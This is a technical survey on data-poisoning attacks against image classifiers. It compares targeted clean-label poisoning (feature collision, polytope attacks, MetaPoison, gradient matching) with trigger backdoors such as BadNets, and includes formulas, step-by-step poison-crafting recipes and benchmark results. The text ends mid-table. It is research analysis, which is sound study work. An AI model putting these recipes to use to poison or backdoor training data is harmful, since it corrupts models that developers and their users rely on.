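# Targeted poisoning and trigger backdoors: learned exceptions or learned rules?

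## What the two attacks do, and what is meant by an exception and a rule

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. The attacker usually acts only on the data, leaving a few doctored examples, often on the open web, where a developer will collect them and train on them with the rest of the data. Two kinds of poisoning produce a model that works normally on almost all inputs but fails where the attacker wants it to. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail on one chosen input, called the target, while a backdoor makes it fail on any input that carries a chosen mark, called the trigger.

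Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, carried out both attacks on an open copy of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match photographs with captions. Their training data held 3 million captioned photographs. In the targeted attack, they chose a photograph and a false category for it, such as basketball, and added the photograph to the training data several times, each time with a different caption about basketball. With three copies added, the model put the photograph in the false category in 40% of attempts. In the backdoor attack, they pasted a small checkerboard patch into the corner of many different photographs and gave them captions about the false category. This attack succeeded about half the time with 300 such photographs in the data, or one example in ten thousand. The only difference in method is that the targeted attack repeats the same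 photograph, while the backdoor attack repeats the patch across different photographs.

The first attacker wanted a model to learn an exception (this photograph is a basketball, whatever it looks like), and the second wanted a model to learn a rule (anything with that patch is a basketball). The models may have learned just that, or "exception" and "rule" may only describe what the attackers wanted. We need some technical tools to tell which.

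### Training, loss and features

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. It contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The training data is a list of inputs, each paired with the label the classifier should give it.

The loss measures how far the model's answers are from those labels. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes training as a search for the parameters that minimize the total loss over the training data. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so the training program searches in small steps. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each training example adds its own term to the gradient, and a poisoned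 example affects the parameters only through that term.

The last layer of a neural network that classifies images picks the label using a list of numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. The space of all such lists is the feature space. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the feature space of the layer just before the last, where the numbers reflect high-level content more than individual pixels. Two images that look quite different to a person can be close together in feature space, and the last layer will then tend to give them the same label.

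### What each attacker wants, and what each controls

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, illustrate targeted poisoning with a photograph of an otter that the attacker wants a network to label as a dog. The attacker may change a small share of the training images, usually under 1%, by amounts that a casual inspection would miss. Write $x^t$ for the target, $y^{adv}$ for the label the attacker wants, and $\Delta_i$ for the change to the $i$-th training image. With $F$ for the network, $\theta$ for its parameters and $L$ for the loss, the attacker's problem is

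$$\min_{\Delta}\; L\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{adv}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training on $N$ images, nearly all of which have $\Delta_i = 0$. In the left-hand part, the attacker looks for the permitted changes that give the trained model the lowest loss on the target *under the wrong label*. The two problems are nested, because the attacker has to anticipate the result of training that someone else will run. Geiping and colleagues get around this with gradient matching, which shapes the poisons so that their gradient with respect to the parameters resembles that of the mislabelled target.

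The target $x^t$ appears only in the attacker's part of the formula. It is not in the training data, and the attacker does not alter it at test time. The attack therefore suits some attackers who cannot alter the target. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but can add to the filter's training data by sending mail to people in the organization that runs it.

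The backdoor attacker's goal has a different shape. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, state it for a problem with two classes. Let $h^*(x)$ be the true label of an input, $\hat h$ the trained model, $t$ the label the attacker wants, and $\text{patch}(x)$ the input with the trigger added. The attacker wants

$$\Pr_{x\,:\,h^*(x)\neq t}\big[\hat h(\text{patch}(x)) = t\big] \;\geq\; 1-\varepsilon$$

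for some small $\varepsilon$, while $\hat h$ stays accurate on ordinary inputs. The trigger must also leave the true label alone, so that $h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x)$. A stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. Gu and colleagues used a yellow Post-it note as one of their triggers, in a network that took stop signs for speed-limit signs whenever the note was there.

In the targeted formula, $x^t$ is one fixed photograph. In the backdoor formula, $x$ is drawn at random from all inputs outside class $t$, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which inputs will appear. The attacker does need access at test time, because someone has to stick the note on the sign. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) uses this distinction to divide the literature into attacks on training alone and attacks on both training and testing.

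Some backdoor papers also give the attacker much more power than any targeted attacker has. Gu and colleagues let the attacker run the entire training process. *Diversity Matters* (2026) uses a narrower threat model, in which the attacker may alter at most a fraction $r$ of the $N$ training examples and can neither influence the victim's training nor know its details. With 50,000 images and $r$ = 1%, that allows 500 poisoned images. This is the fair model to compare with targeted poisoning, because both attackers then work only on the training data until the backdoor attacker uses the trigger at test time.

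The usual measure, the attack success rate, is also defined differently for the two attacks. For a backdoor, it is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that get the attacker's label (*LoRA as Oracle*, 2026), and it can be measured on a single poisoned model. For a targeted attack, it is the share of attempts that succeed. Shafahi and colleagues' 100% success rate on a task of telling dogs from fish came from 1,099 separate training runs, each with its own target.

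### Clean-label and mislabelled attacks

A mislabelled attack, which many papers call dirty-label, uses poisons with wrong labels. A clean-label attack uses poisons whose labels a human checker would accept. The otter attack is clean-label, since its poisons are barely altered photographs of labradors, labelled as labradors. The attacks by Carlini and Terzis are mislabelled, because their captions are false. The method in *Diversity Matters* is also mislabelled, because it takes images from outside the attacker's class, adds the trigger, and changes the label to $t$. A carrier is an ordinary input with a trigger added.

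Clean labels matter when the attacker does not control the labelling. Shafahi and colleagues imagine an attacker who leaves images on the web for a scraper to find; whoever labels the images afterwards will go by what they see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says researchers mostly study targeted poisoning in clean-label form because an attacker who can choose labels can simply add the target itself under the wrong label and let the network fit it. Backdoor research began with mislabelled carriers. Clean-label backdoors came later and, according to NIST, typically need more poisons.

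All four combinations exist.

| Attack | Training inputs | Training labels | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, mislabelled | Attacker adds copies of the target | Wrong | Untouched |
| Targeted, clean-label | Attacker slightly alters ordinary images, usually from the class they want | Correct | Untouched |
| Backdoor, mislabelled | Attacker adds the trigger to images of other classes | Wrong | Attacker adds the trigger |
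| Backdoor, clean-label | Attacker adds the trigger, or features that resemble it, to images of the class they want | Correct | Attacker adds the trigger |

Comparing a clean-label targeted attack with a mislabelled backdoor therefore changes both the type of attack and whether the labels are correct, so a difference in the results may come from the labels.

### Memorization, exceptions and rules

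Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorization a precise meaning. Let $A$ be a training procedure, $S$ the training data, and $(x_i, y_i)$ one example in it. Then

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives the example its recorded label. The second is the same probability when the developer removes that example before training. These are probabilities because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the parameters.

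In an invented example, a data set contains a sharp photograph of a bee on a flower and hundreds like it. Of 100 models trained with the photograph, 99 classify it as a bee, and of 100 trained without it, 97 do. The score is 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because the models can learn nearly everything they need from the other bee photographs. Another photograph shows a blurred bee from below, against a window. Of 100 models trained with this one, 96 classify it correctly, but only 11 of 100 trained without it do, so the score is 0.85. A picture of a bee mislabeled as a chair might score higher still, since hardly any model would classify it as a chair without training on that picture. Feldman suggests a cut-off such as 0.5 for calling a label memorized.

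Scoring real data by retraining without each example in turn would take millions of training runs for a collection of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, and those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

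Memorization in this sense can help a network generalize to inputs that were never in its training data. Natural data contains many rare kinds of thing, and a network meets some of them only once. Feldman argues that the network cannot tell from one example whether it has met a rare but real kind or a fluke, so the most accurate policy is to memorize both. Memorizing the real kind helps when another example of it turns up. Feldman and Zhang looked for such cases by applying the same subtraction to test images. They measured how much one training image changes the accuracy on one test image, which they call influence. In ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image markedly raised the accuracy on a particular test image, usually one that looked very similar.

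The affected set of a poisoning is all the inputs whose predictions it changes. An exception is a learned answer that goes against the pattern in the rest of the data and applies only to one input or its near copies, so its affected set is tiny. A rule is a learned link between a shared feature and an answer. It also applies to unseen inputs with that feature, so its affected set is open-ended.

The targeted attacker's formula requires an error on $x^t$ but places no condition on the photographs that resemble it, so it does not fix the affected set. A check of overall accuracy would hardly reveal errors on those photographs, since fifty extra errors in a test set of 50,000 lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) states that attacks designed for specific test inputs are not expected to generalize to others, even within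 the same class. This is reasonable, but only measurement can confirm it. The field's vocabulary doesn't help much either, since Geiping and colleagues describe targeted poisoning as, in effect, a backdoor that only one image triggers.

Feldman's measure cannot settle the matter either, because it applies only to examples in the training data. If the attacker inserts the target under a false label, as Carlini and Terzis did, the target does have a score, and presumably the poisons jointly account for the error. In a clean-label attack the target is absent from the data, so it has no score. One could borrow the idea of influence, remove all the poisons together, and measure how much the probability of the attacker's label falls on the target. Feldman and Zhang did not propose this test, and it would not separate the two attacks, because the fall would be large for any successfully attacked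 target and just as large for a triggered input under a working backdoor. The test would show only that the poisons caused the error, so other evidence is needed to tell whether the network stored an exception or learned a rule.

The literature suggests three answers. The first is that the two attacks differ in kind, because a targeted error is an exception and a trigger is a rule. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) similarly contrasts random mislabelling, whose damage stays with the mislabelled examples, with a shared trigger, whose damage spreads. The second answer is that both are memorization, which is possible because a network has spare capacity to fit irrelevant data on top of its real task. Manoj and Blum develop this idea for backdoors. The third answer is that both are generalization, in which the network applies what it learned from the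 poisons to a target or a new carrier that shares features with them.

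## How feature collision and gradient matching change one prediction

The simplest targeted attack adds the target itself to the training data under the wrong label and relies on the network to memorize it. Clean-label attacks instead use correctly labelled images that affect training much as the mislabelled target would have. Feature collision places these images close to the target in feature space, while gradient matching makes their effect on the parameters similar to that of the mislabelled target.

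### Copying the target's features

The attack by Shafahi and colleagues starts with a target $t$, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image $b$ from the class the attacker wants, such as a dog. Write $f(x)$ for the point in feature space where the network places an image $x$. The poison is

$$p=\arg\min_{x}\;\|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the fish in feature space. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the squared distance between the poison and the dog in pixel space. If $\beta$ were zero, the fish photograph itself would be a perfect solution, and the attacker would be back to inserting the target under a wrong label. With a suitable $\beta$, the result looks like the dog to a person but has nearly the same features as the fish. To find it, the attacker's program starts from the dog and repeats two steps. It changes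 the pixels slightly to bring the features closer to the fish's, then moves the pixels part of the way back to the original dog.

A human labels the poison "dog", and the victim trains on it. Suppose the victim keeps the earlier layers frozen and trains only the last one, which is common practice when someone adapts a ready-made network to a new task with little data. For each class $c$, the last layer computes a score

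$$s_c(x)=w_c\cdot f(x)+a_c ,$$

and the class with the highest score wins. If $f(p)=f(t)$, then $s_c(p)=s_c(t)$ for every class, whatever weights $w_c$ and constants $a_c$ the training produces. A last layer that labels the poison "dog" must therefore label the fish "dog" as well. In practice the two points are only close together, so the attack also needs the poison to lie further from the boundary between the classes than it lies from the fish.

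The last layer must also fit the poison. In the dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues froze InceptionV3, a network already trained on ImageNet, and trained a new last layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and one poison. That layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 images, enough to fit all of them exactly. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, but Shafahi and colleagues warn that this rate won't generally carry over to other tasks of this type. The poisoned models gave the wrong label with a median probability of 99.6%. The single poison turned the boundary between dogs and fish by 23 degrees on average, yet accuracy on the test images fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, a net loss of about two of the 1,099 images. The boundary could therefore turn a long way without crossing many ordinary photographs.

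The argument fails when the victim retrains every layer, because then $f$ changes too. Shafahi and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a reduced version of AlexNet, an older network. They made a poison frog image that collided with a target airplane in feature space. After retraining, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the boundary in the last layer had hardly moved. Retraining had changed the early layers so that they separated the two images, which was not hard because the images had never looked alike.

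To stop this, Shafahi and colleagues used many poisons and laid a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, over each base image before running the collision procedure. This made it harder for the early layers to separate the poisons from the target. With 50 such poisons, about 60% of attempts to get a bird classified as a dog succeeded. This time training moved the target through feature space into the dog class along with the poisons, while the boundary stayed where it was. The watermark also makes the attack more like the crude one it imitates, because nearly a third of each poison's pixel content is the target under a wrong label.

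### Surrounding the target

A feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's feature extractor, since two images that coincide in one network's feature space usually don't coincide in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, proposed placing several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. Their attack, Convex Polytope, looks for poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ that satisfy

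$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j=1 .$$

With two poisons, this puts the target on the line segment between them. With three, the target lies inside a triangle, and with more, inside a solid shape called a convex polytope.

Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target is such a mixture, every linear classifier that gives all the poisons a certain label also gives it to the target, and that this guarantee fails if the target is not such a mixture. Suppose the attacker wants a frog classified as a ship, and define an image's lead as its ship score minus its frog score. The lead is a linear function of the features (plus a constant), so the target's lead is the same mixture of the poisons' leads. If two poisons lead by 2 and 4 and the target lies halfway between them, the target leads by 3. When all the poisons are classified as ships, their leads are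 positive, so the target's lead is positive too and the frog is classified as a ship. If the target lies outside the polytope, a flat boundary can pass between it and the poisons, so some linear classifier will label the poisons as ships and the target as a frog. A collision can therefore fail even when the poisons are the nearest training examples to the target.

The attacker cannot check the condition in the victim's network, so Zhu and colleagues imposed it, as nearly as possible, on $m$ substitute networks at once. Their program minimizes

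$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|f^{(i)}(t)-\sum_{j}c^{(i)}_j f^{(i)}(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f^{(i)}(t)\|^2}$$

while it keeps each poison's pixels close to those of its base image. Each network has its own weights $c^{(i)}_j$, so the target may sit at a different place inside each polytope.

Zhu and colleagues tested Convex Polytope by poisoning five ship images in a set of 500, which the victim used to train only its last layer. They used 50 frog images as targets, 18 substitute networks and eight victim networks, two of which had designs not found among the substitutes. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any victim, while Convex Polytope succeeded close to half the time or more against most. When the victims retrained all their layers, the success rate dropped almost to zero. It recovered to over 60% on designs also found among the substitutes, but only after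 Zhu and colleagues imposed the polytope condition at several depths of the network.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this method. The quantity it minimizes reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so nothing pushes the target further in. The target tends to end up just inside the edge, where a small difference between the substitute networks and the victim's can leave it outside. To correct this, they set every weight to $1/k$, so that the target has to match the average of the poisons, at their centre.

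Fixing the weights also removed the slowest step of the computation. For 4,000 rounds of optimization, the time fell from 1,002 minutes to 47. When the victims retrained all their layers, the best version of the attack succeeded 26.75 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope. To check that centring was the reason, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other fixed sets of weights, and those that spread the weight more evenly generally did better. (They also aimed the attack at several views of the same car, which makes it less clearly an attack on one input.)

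The theorem applies to every point in the polytope, so any other photograph whose features fall inside it also gets the poisons' label. The attacker singles out the target only by building the polytope around it. If only the target is misclassified, that is because no other photograph's features happen to fall inside.

### Looking ahead through training

Feature collision and both polytope attacks depend on a guess about how features will correspond to labels after training. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) returned to the attacker's actual two-level problem, a search for poisons that lower the target's loss under the wrong label (the adversarial loss, $L_{adv}$), with the victim's whole training run nested inside it. Solving this exactly would require computing how each pixel of each poison affects the final parameters, which is not feasible for a deep network.

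MetaPoison looks only two training steps ahead. Write $\Delta$ for the changes to the poisoned images and $L_{train}$ for the victim's ordinary loss. Then one round of the attack is

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(\theta_0,\Delta),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{train}(\theta_1,\Delta),$$

$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\eta\,\nabla_{\Delta}L_{adv}(\theta_2),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The poisons influence $\theta_2$ through both training steps, so the attacker can compute how a small change in any of their pixels would alter the target's loss two steps later.

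Poisons made this way for a single network work only on that network, at that point in its training. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 networks at different stages, from newly started to well trained, and averaged the adversarial loss over all of them. Between rounds, they trained each network a little further and restarted any that had finished training. After 60 rounds, which took about six hours on one GPU for 500 poisons, the images pushed the target towards the wrong label at almost any stage of training.

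The first comparison between the attack and feature collision used Shafahi and colleagues' conditions, where the victim retrains all the layers of an existing network. About 25 poisons among 50,000 images were enough for the attack to reach a 100% success rate without a watermark, while feature collision failed without its watermark.

Huang and colleagues then plotted the features from a successful attack with five poisons. Before retraining, the poisons lay apart from both the target and the other images of its class. After retraining, the target had crossed the boundary to the poisons' side. So a targeted attack does not need a feature collision. The plot flattens feature space to two dimensions, but this kind of flattening can only bring points closer together, so images that are apart in the plot are also apart in the full space. The plot cannot rule out that the poisons shared some less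 obvious feature with the target. Huang and colleagues expect that people will find it hard to interpret what the poisons do.

MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks that the victim trains from scratch. For each of ten target images, Huang and colleagues trained six networks on data in which 1% of the images were poisons. Depending on the type of network and the pair of classes, between 40% and 90% of the networks gave the target the attacker's label. Feature collision never succeeded in the same test. On Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users cannot see how it trains models, MetaPoison succeeded more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of the images poisoned.

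Two variants of the attack are harder to explain as the target taking its label from training images that resemble it. In one, Huang and colleagues spread the poisons evenly over all ten classes, so only a tenth of them carried the label intended for the target. The target still got that label 40–50% of the time. In the other, they altered only images of the target's own class, kept the correct labels, and made the model misclassify the target in 95–100% of attempts. Both variants needed to poison 10% of the data, far more than usual, which in the second variant meant altering every image in the target's class.

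### Matching the gradient

The computation MetaPoison needs grows quickly with the size of the data. Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one graphics processor. Their method, gradient matching, needs less than four hours because it replaces the simulated training with a condition on a single gradient.

The condition follows from what the crude attack does. If the mislabelled target were in the training data, it would contribute the gradient

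$$g_t=\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{adv}\big),$$

and each training step would move the parameters a little in the direction $-g_t$, which lowers the adversarial loss. The clean-label attacker has only $P$ poisons with correct labels, whose average gradient is

$$g_p=\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta L\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

A training step of size $\alpha$ on the poisons changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta-\alpha g_p$. For a small step, the adversarial loss then changes according to

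$$L_{adv}(\theta-\alpha g_p)\approx L_{adv}(\theta)-\alpha\, g_t\cdot g_p .$$

If $g_p=g_t$, the poisons do exactly what the mislabelled target would have done. This would have to hold at every $\theta$ that the victim's training passes through, which is too much to ask, because gradients vary enormously in size during training. But the adversarial loss falls whenever $g_t\cdot g_p$ is positive, so it is enough for the two gradients to point in roughly the same direction. Geiping and colleagues therefore minimize

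$$\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{g_t\cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

The attack runs as follows.

1. Take a network already trained on clean data and hold its parameters $\theta$ fixed.
2. Choose $P$ training images that already have the label $y^{adv}$, and give each a random change within the permitted pixel range.
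3. Shift, crop and flip the altered images at random, as the victim's training program will probably do, and compute $\mathcal B$.
4. Adjust the changes to lower $\mathcal B$, and cut back any that exceed the pixel limit. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 250 rounds.
5. Do all this from eight random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal B$.

A model with two parameters can illustrate one training step. Each image is a pair of numbers $(x_1,x_2)$ with the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "otter". With logistic loss, an image labelled "dog" has the gradient $-(1-q)\,(x_1,x_2)$, where $q=1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ is the model's probability for "dog". The current weights are $w=(1,-1)$. The target is an otter at $(1,2)$, and the attacker has two poisons labelled "dog".

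| Image | Position | Score | $q$ | Gradient for the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | (−0.73, −1.46) |
| Poison A | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 | (−0.54, −0.27) |
| Poison B | (0, 1) | −1 | 0.27 | (0, −0.73) |

The average of the two poison gradients is (−0.27, −0.50). It is about a third as long as the target's gradient but points in almost the same direction, with $\mathcal B$ below 0.001. A step of size 1 on the poisons subtracts this average from the parameters, so $w$ becomes (1.27, −0.50). The target's score is now 1.27 − 1.00 = 0.27, so the model classifies the otter as a dog, although it never trained on the otter.

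The target equals half of poison A plus one and a half times poison B, so any parameters that give both poisons a positive score also give the target one, even though neither poison coincides with it. In a model this simple, matching the gradient is much the same as surrounding the target. The step also changes other predictions. The model still classifies an otter at (−1, 2) correctly, with a score of −2.27, but the score of an otter at (1, 2.2), close to the target, rises from −1.20 to 0.17, so the model now classifies it as a dog too.

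A deep network's gradients cover millions of parameters in many layers, so poisons can match the target's gradient without being near the target in feature space. In a poisoned CIFAR-10 network, Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons were distributed like clean images and did not collide with the target.

They also proved that if the two gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, the adversarial loss keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. The attacker aligns the gradients at only one setting of the parameters, however, so the alignment may not last. They therefore measured it during real training runs. The average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas training on clean data soon began to push the model away from the attacker's label.

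The tests on CIFAR-10 used ten random combinations of target and label, with eight newly trained networks for each. The attacker altered 1% of the training images by up to 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. Every attempt succeeded when the victim trained on these images without further changes. When the victim randomly flipped and cropped the images, 32.5% of attempts succeeded if the attacker had not allowed for this, and 91.25% succeeded if the attacker had built the flips and crops into the attack, as in step 3.

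The ImageNet results made the method well known. With 0.1% of the training images changed by at most 8 levels per pixel, a network trained from scratch classified the otter as a Labrador. Even with half as many poisons, the attack on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, succeeded for eight of ten targets (80%), with one training run per target. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the poisons all come from one of them, so 0.1% of the images is roughly the whole class. The attacker would have to alter nearly every Labrador image in the training set, or about half of them for the 80% result.

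Geiping and colleagues also tried to hit several unrelated targets at once. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the success rate per target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and about 36% with four. They attribute the drop to each target's gradient getting a smaller share of the poisons, and to randomly chosen targets having little in common for the poisons to exploit. We would expect this result if each error were a separate exception that needed its own poisons, although similar targets might well have needed fewer.

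### The same attacks under common conditions

Each attack's inventors measured these success rates in their own experiments, with different networks, data sizes, pixel limits and training methods. To compare the attacks fairly, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first reproduced the original conditions as closely as they could, and got 92% for feature collision and 88% for Convex Polytope. Then they changed one condition at a time. Feature collision fell to 4% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of the small AlexNet, and to 7% when no pixel could change by more than 8 levels. Random flips and crops, together with a more common training algorithm, cut feature collision to 51% and Convex Polytope to below 20%.

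For the benchmark itself, they chose targets and classes at random and limited every pixel change to 8 levels. In one test, the victim trained only the last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, including 25 poisons, and the attacker knew the frozen layers. In the other, the victim trained a network from scratch on all 50,000 images, including 500 poisons. They repeated both tests on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

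| Attack | CIFAR-10, last layer only | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, last layer only | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 1.3 | 49 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 0.7 | 14 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 2.3 | 100 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | not tested | 26 | not tested | 32 |

The paper's appendix gives lower CIFAR-10 success rates for feature collision (16%) and Convex Polytope (24%) with only the last layer trained, but the attacks rank in the same order. When the victim's frozen layers came from a different network than the attacker's, no attack in the table exceeded 11% on either dataset.

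The results support the theory fairly well. Bullseye Polytope excels when the victim's features stay fixed, but when they change, only gradient matching has much success on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching's 26% success rate there is an average over three types of victim. It reached 45% against ResNet-18, the type on which Schwarzschild and colleagues made the poisons, and 8% against VGG11, an older design. Bullseye Polytope's 44% on TinyImageNet is an apparent exception, but that test had only 25 trials, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in eleven to gradient matching's eight.

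Geiping and colleagues compared MetaPoison, which was not part of the benchmark, with their own method, gradient matching, on CIFAR-10 with a looser limit of 16 levels. On ResNet-18, MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time and gradient matching 90%. Under the same conditions, the objectives of Bullseye Polytope and feature collision succeeded 3.75% and 1.25% of the time. But on a network with only six layers and a limit of 32 levels, they succeeded 78.75% and 52.5% of the time, so copying features can still work when a network is trained from scratch if it is shallow enough.

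Researchers still use these attacks in experiments. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching on 900 combinations of target and label in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between targets. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching as the standard targeted attacks for testing a new defence.

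Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the planted error carried over to a mirror image of the target, which bears on whether the error is an exception. They showed the victim the mirror image instead of the target itself after it had trained on the poisons. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. In most cases, then, the feature-collision error did not extend even to a mirrored copy of the photograph. However, the victims had trained without random flips, so they had not learned to treat mirror images alike. Victims trained with flips might repeat the error on mirror images more often.

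## How a trigger backdoor is learned

A backdoor needs none of the careful optimization behind clean-label targeted attacks. Ordinary training on mislabelled carriers is enough.

### The standard recipe

Gu and colleagues introduced the recipe with BadNets, their name for networks that contain a backdoor. They tried it first on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. Pick a random fraction of the training images.
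2. Make a copy of each and brighten one pixel in the bottom right corner.
3. Give each copy the label the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training data and retrain a standard network on everything.

They did this for all 90 ordered pairs of digits, so that a 7 with the bright pixel would count as a 1 in one network and as a 2 in another. Each network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of stamped test images it had never seen, and its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the pixel had to turn every digit into the next one up, so the network had to read the digit as well as detect the pixel. It got 0.56% of the stamped images wrong, about the same as its error on ordinary ones. Their stop-sign attack worked on 90–94% of test signs, whether the sticker showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower.

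Gu and colleagues sometimes adjusted the settings to make training converge, but the attack doesn't depend on this. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a fixed training procedure and found that about 75 stamped images among 50,000 were enough to implant the backdoor.

A poisoned training set might contain a 7 that is stamped with a bright pixel and labelled "1". The network cannot fit that label from the shape of the digit, because thousands of other 7s are labelled "7". As Goldblum and colleagues explain, only the trigger connects the image to its new label. The network could still fit each stamped image by its own peculiarities, such as a crooked stroke, as it might fit any mislabelled image. But those peculiarities differ from image to image, while the bright pixel is in all of them, so the network can fit them all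 by learning one link from the pixel to the label.

### A worked example

A linear classifier provides a simple numerical example of this. Let each input have two coordinates. The first represents the ordinary content of an image, and the second represents the trigger and is 0 in every clean input. The classifier gives an input $x$ the score $w\cdot x$ and labels it plus if the score is positive and minus if it is negative. A maximum-margin classifier uses the shortest $w$ that gives every plus example a score of at least 1 and every minus example at most −1.

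| Training example | Label | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, (1, 0) | plus | $w_1\ge 1$ |
| Clean, (−1, 0) | minus | $w_1\ge 1$ |
| Poison, (−1, 1) | plus | $w_2\ge 1+w_1$ |

The shortest $w$ that meets all three conditions is (1, 2). Without the poison it would be (1, 0).

Adding the trigger to an unseen minus input at (−1.5, 0) moves it to (−1.5, 1). Its score rises from −1.5 to 0.5, so the classifier labels it plus, although the training data had no input at that position. The trigger adds 2 to any score, so an input at (−2.5, 1) scores only −0.5 and stays minus. The attack success rate on minus inputs is therefore the share whose first coordinate is above −2. Without the trigger, the second coordinate is 0 and the poisoned classifier gives the same scores as the clean one.

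Suppose instead that the attacker wants an error on one particular input. Add a third coordinate for a feature that only this input has. The clean examples become (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), and the attacker inserts the target, (−1, 0, 1), labeled plus. The conditions have the same form as before, with $w_3$ in place of $w_2$, and the solution is $w=(1,0,2)$. The target now scores 1 and gets the wrong label. Every other input has 0 in the third coordinate, so its score depends only on its ordinary content and its label stays the same.

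This comparison is our own, not the papers'. In both cases, the classifier gives a weight of 2 to a feature that separates the poison from the clean data. In the first case, the attacker can cause the same error on other inputs by adding the feature to them. In the second, the error affects only the target because no other input has the feature. A near copy of the target at (−1.1, 0, 0.9) would have most of the feature, so its classification would also flip, with a score of 0.7.

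Real carriers have both kinds of feature. Suppose the attacker stamps $k$ different carriers, and each has 1 in the trigger coordinate and 1 in a coordinate of its own. Write $w_2$ for the weight on the trigger and $q$ for the weight on each peculiarity. Every poison then requires $w_2+q\ge 2$, and the shortest solution minimizes $w_2^2+kq^2$, which gives

$$w_2=\frac{2k}{k+1},\qquad q=\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

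| Different carriers, $k$ | Weight on the trigger | Weight on each peculiarity | Score of an unseen input at −1.5 with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
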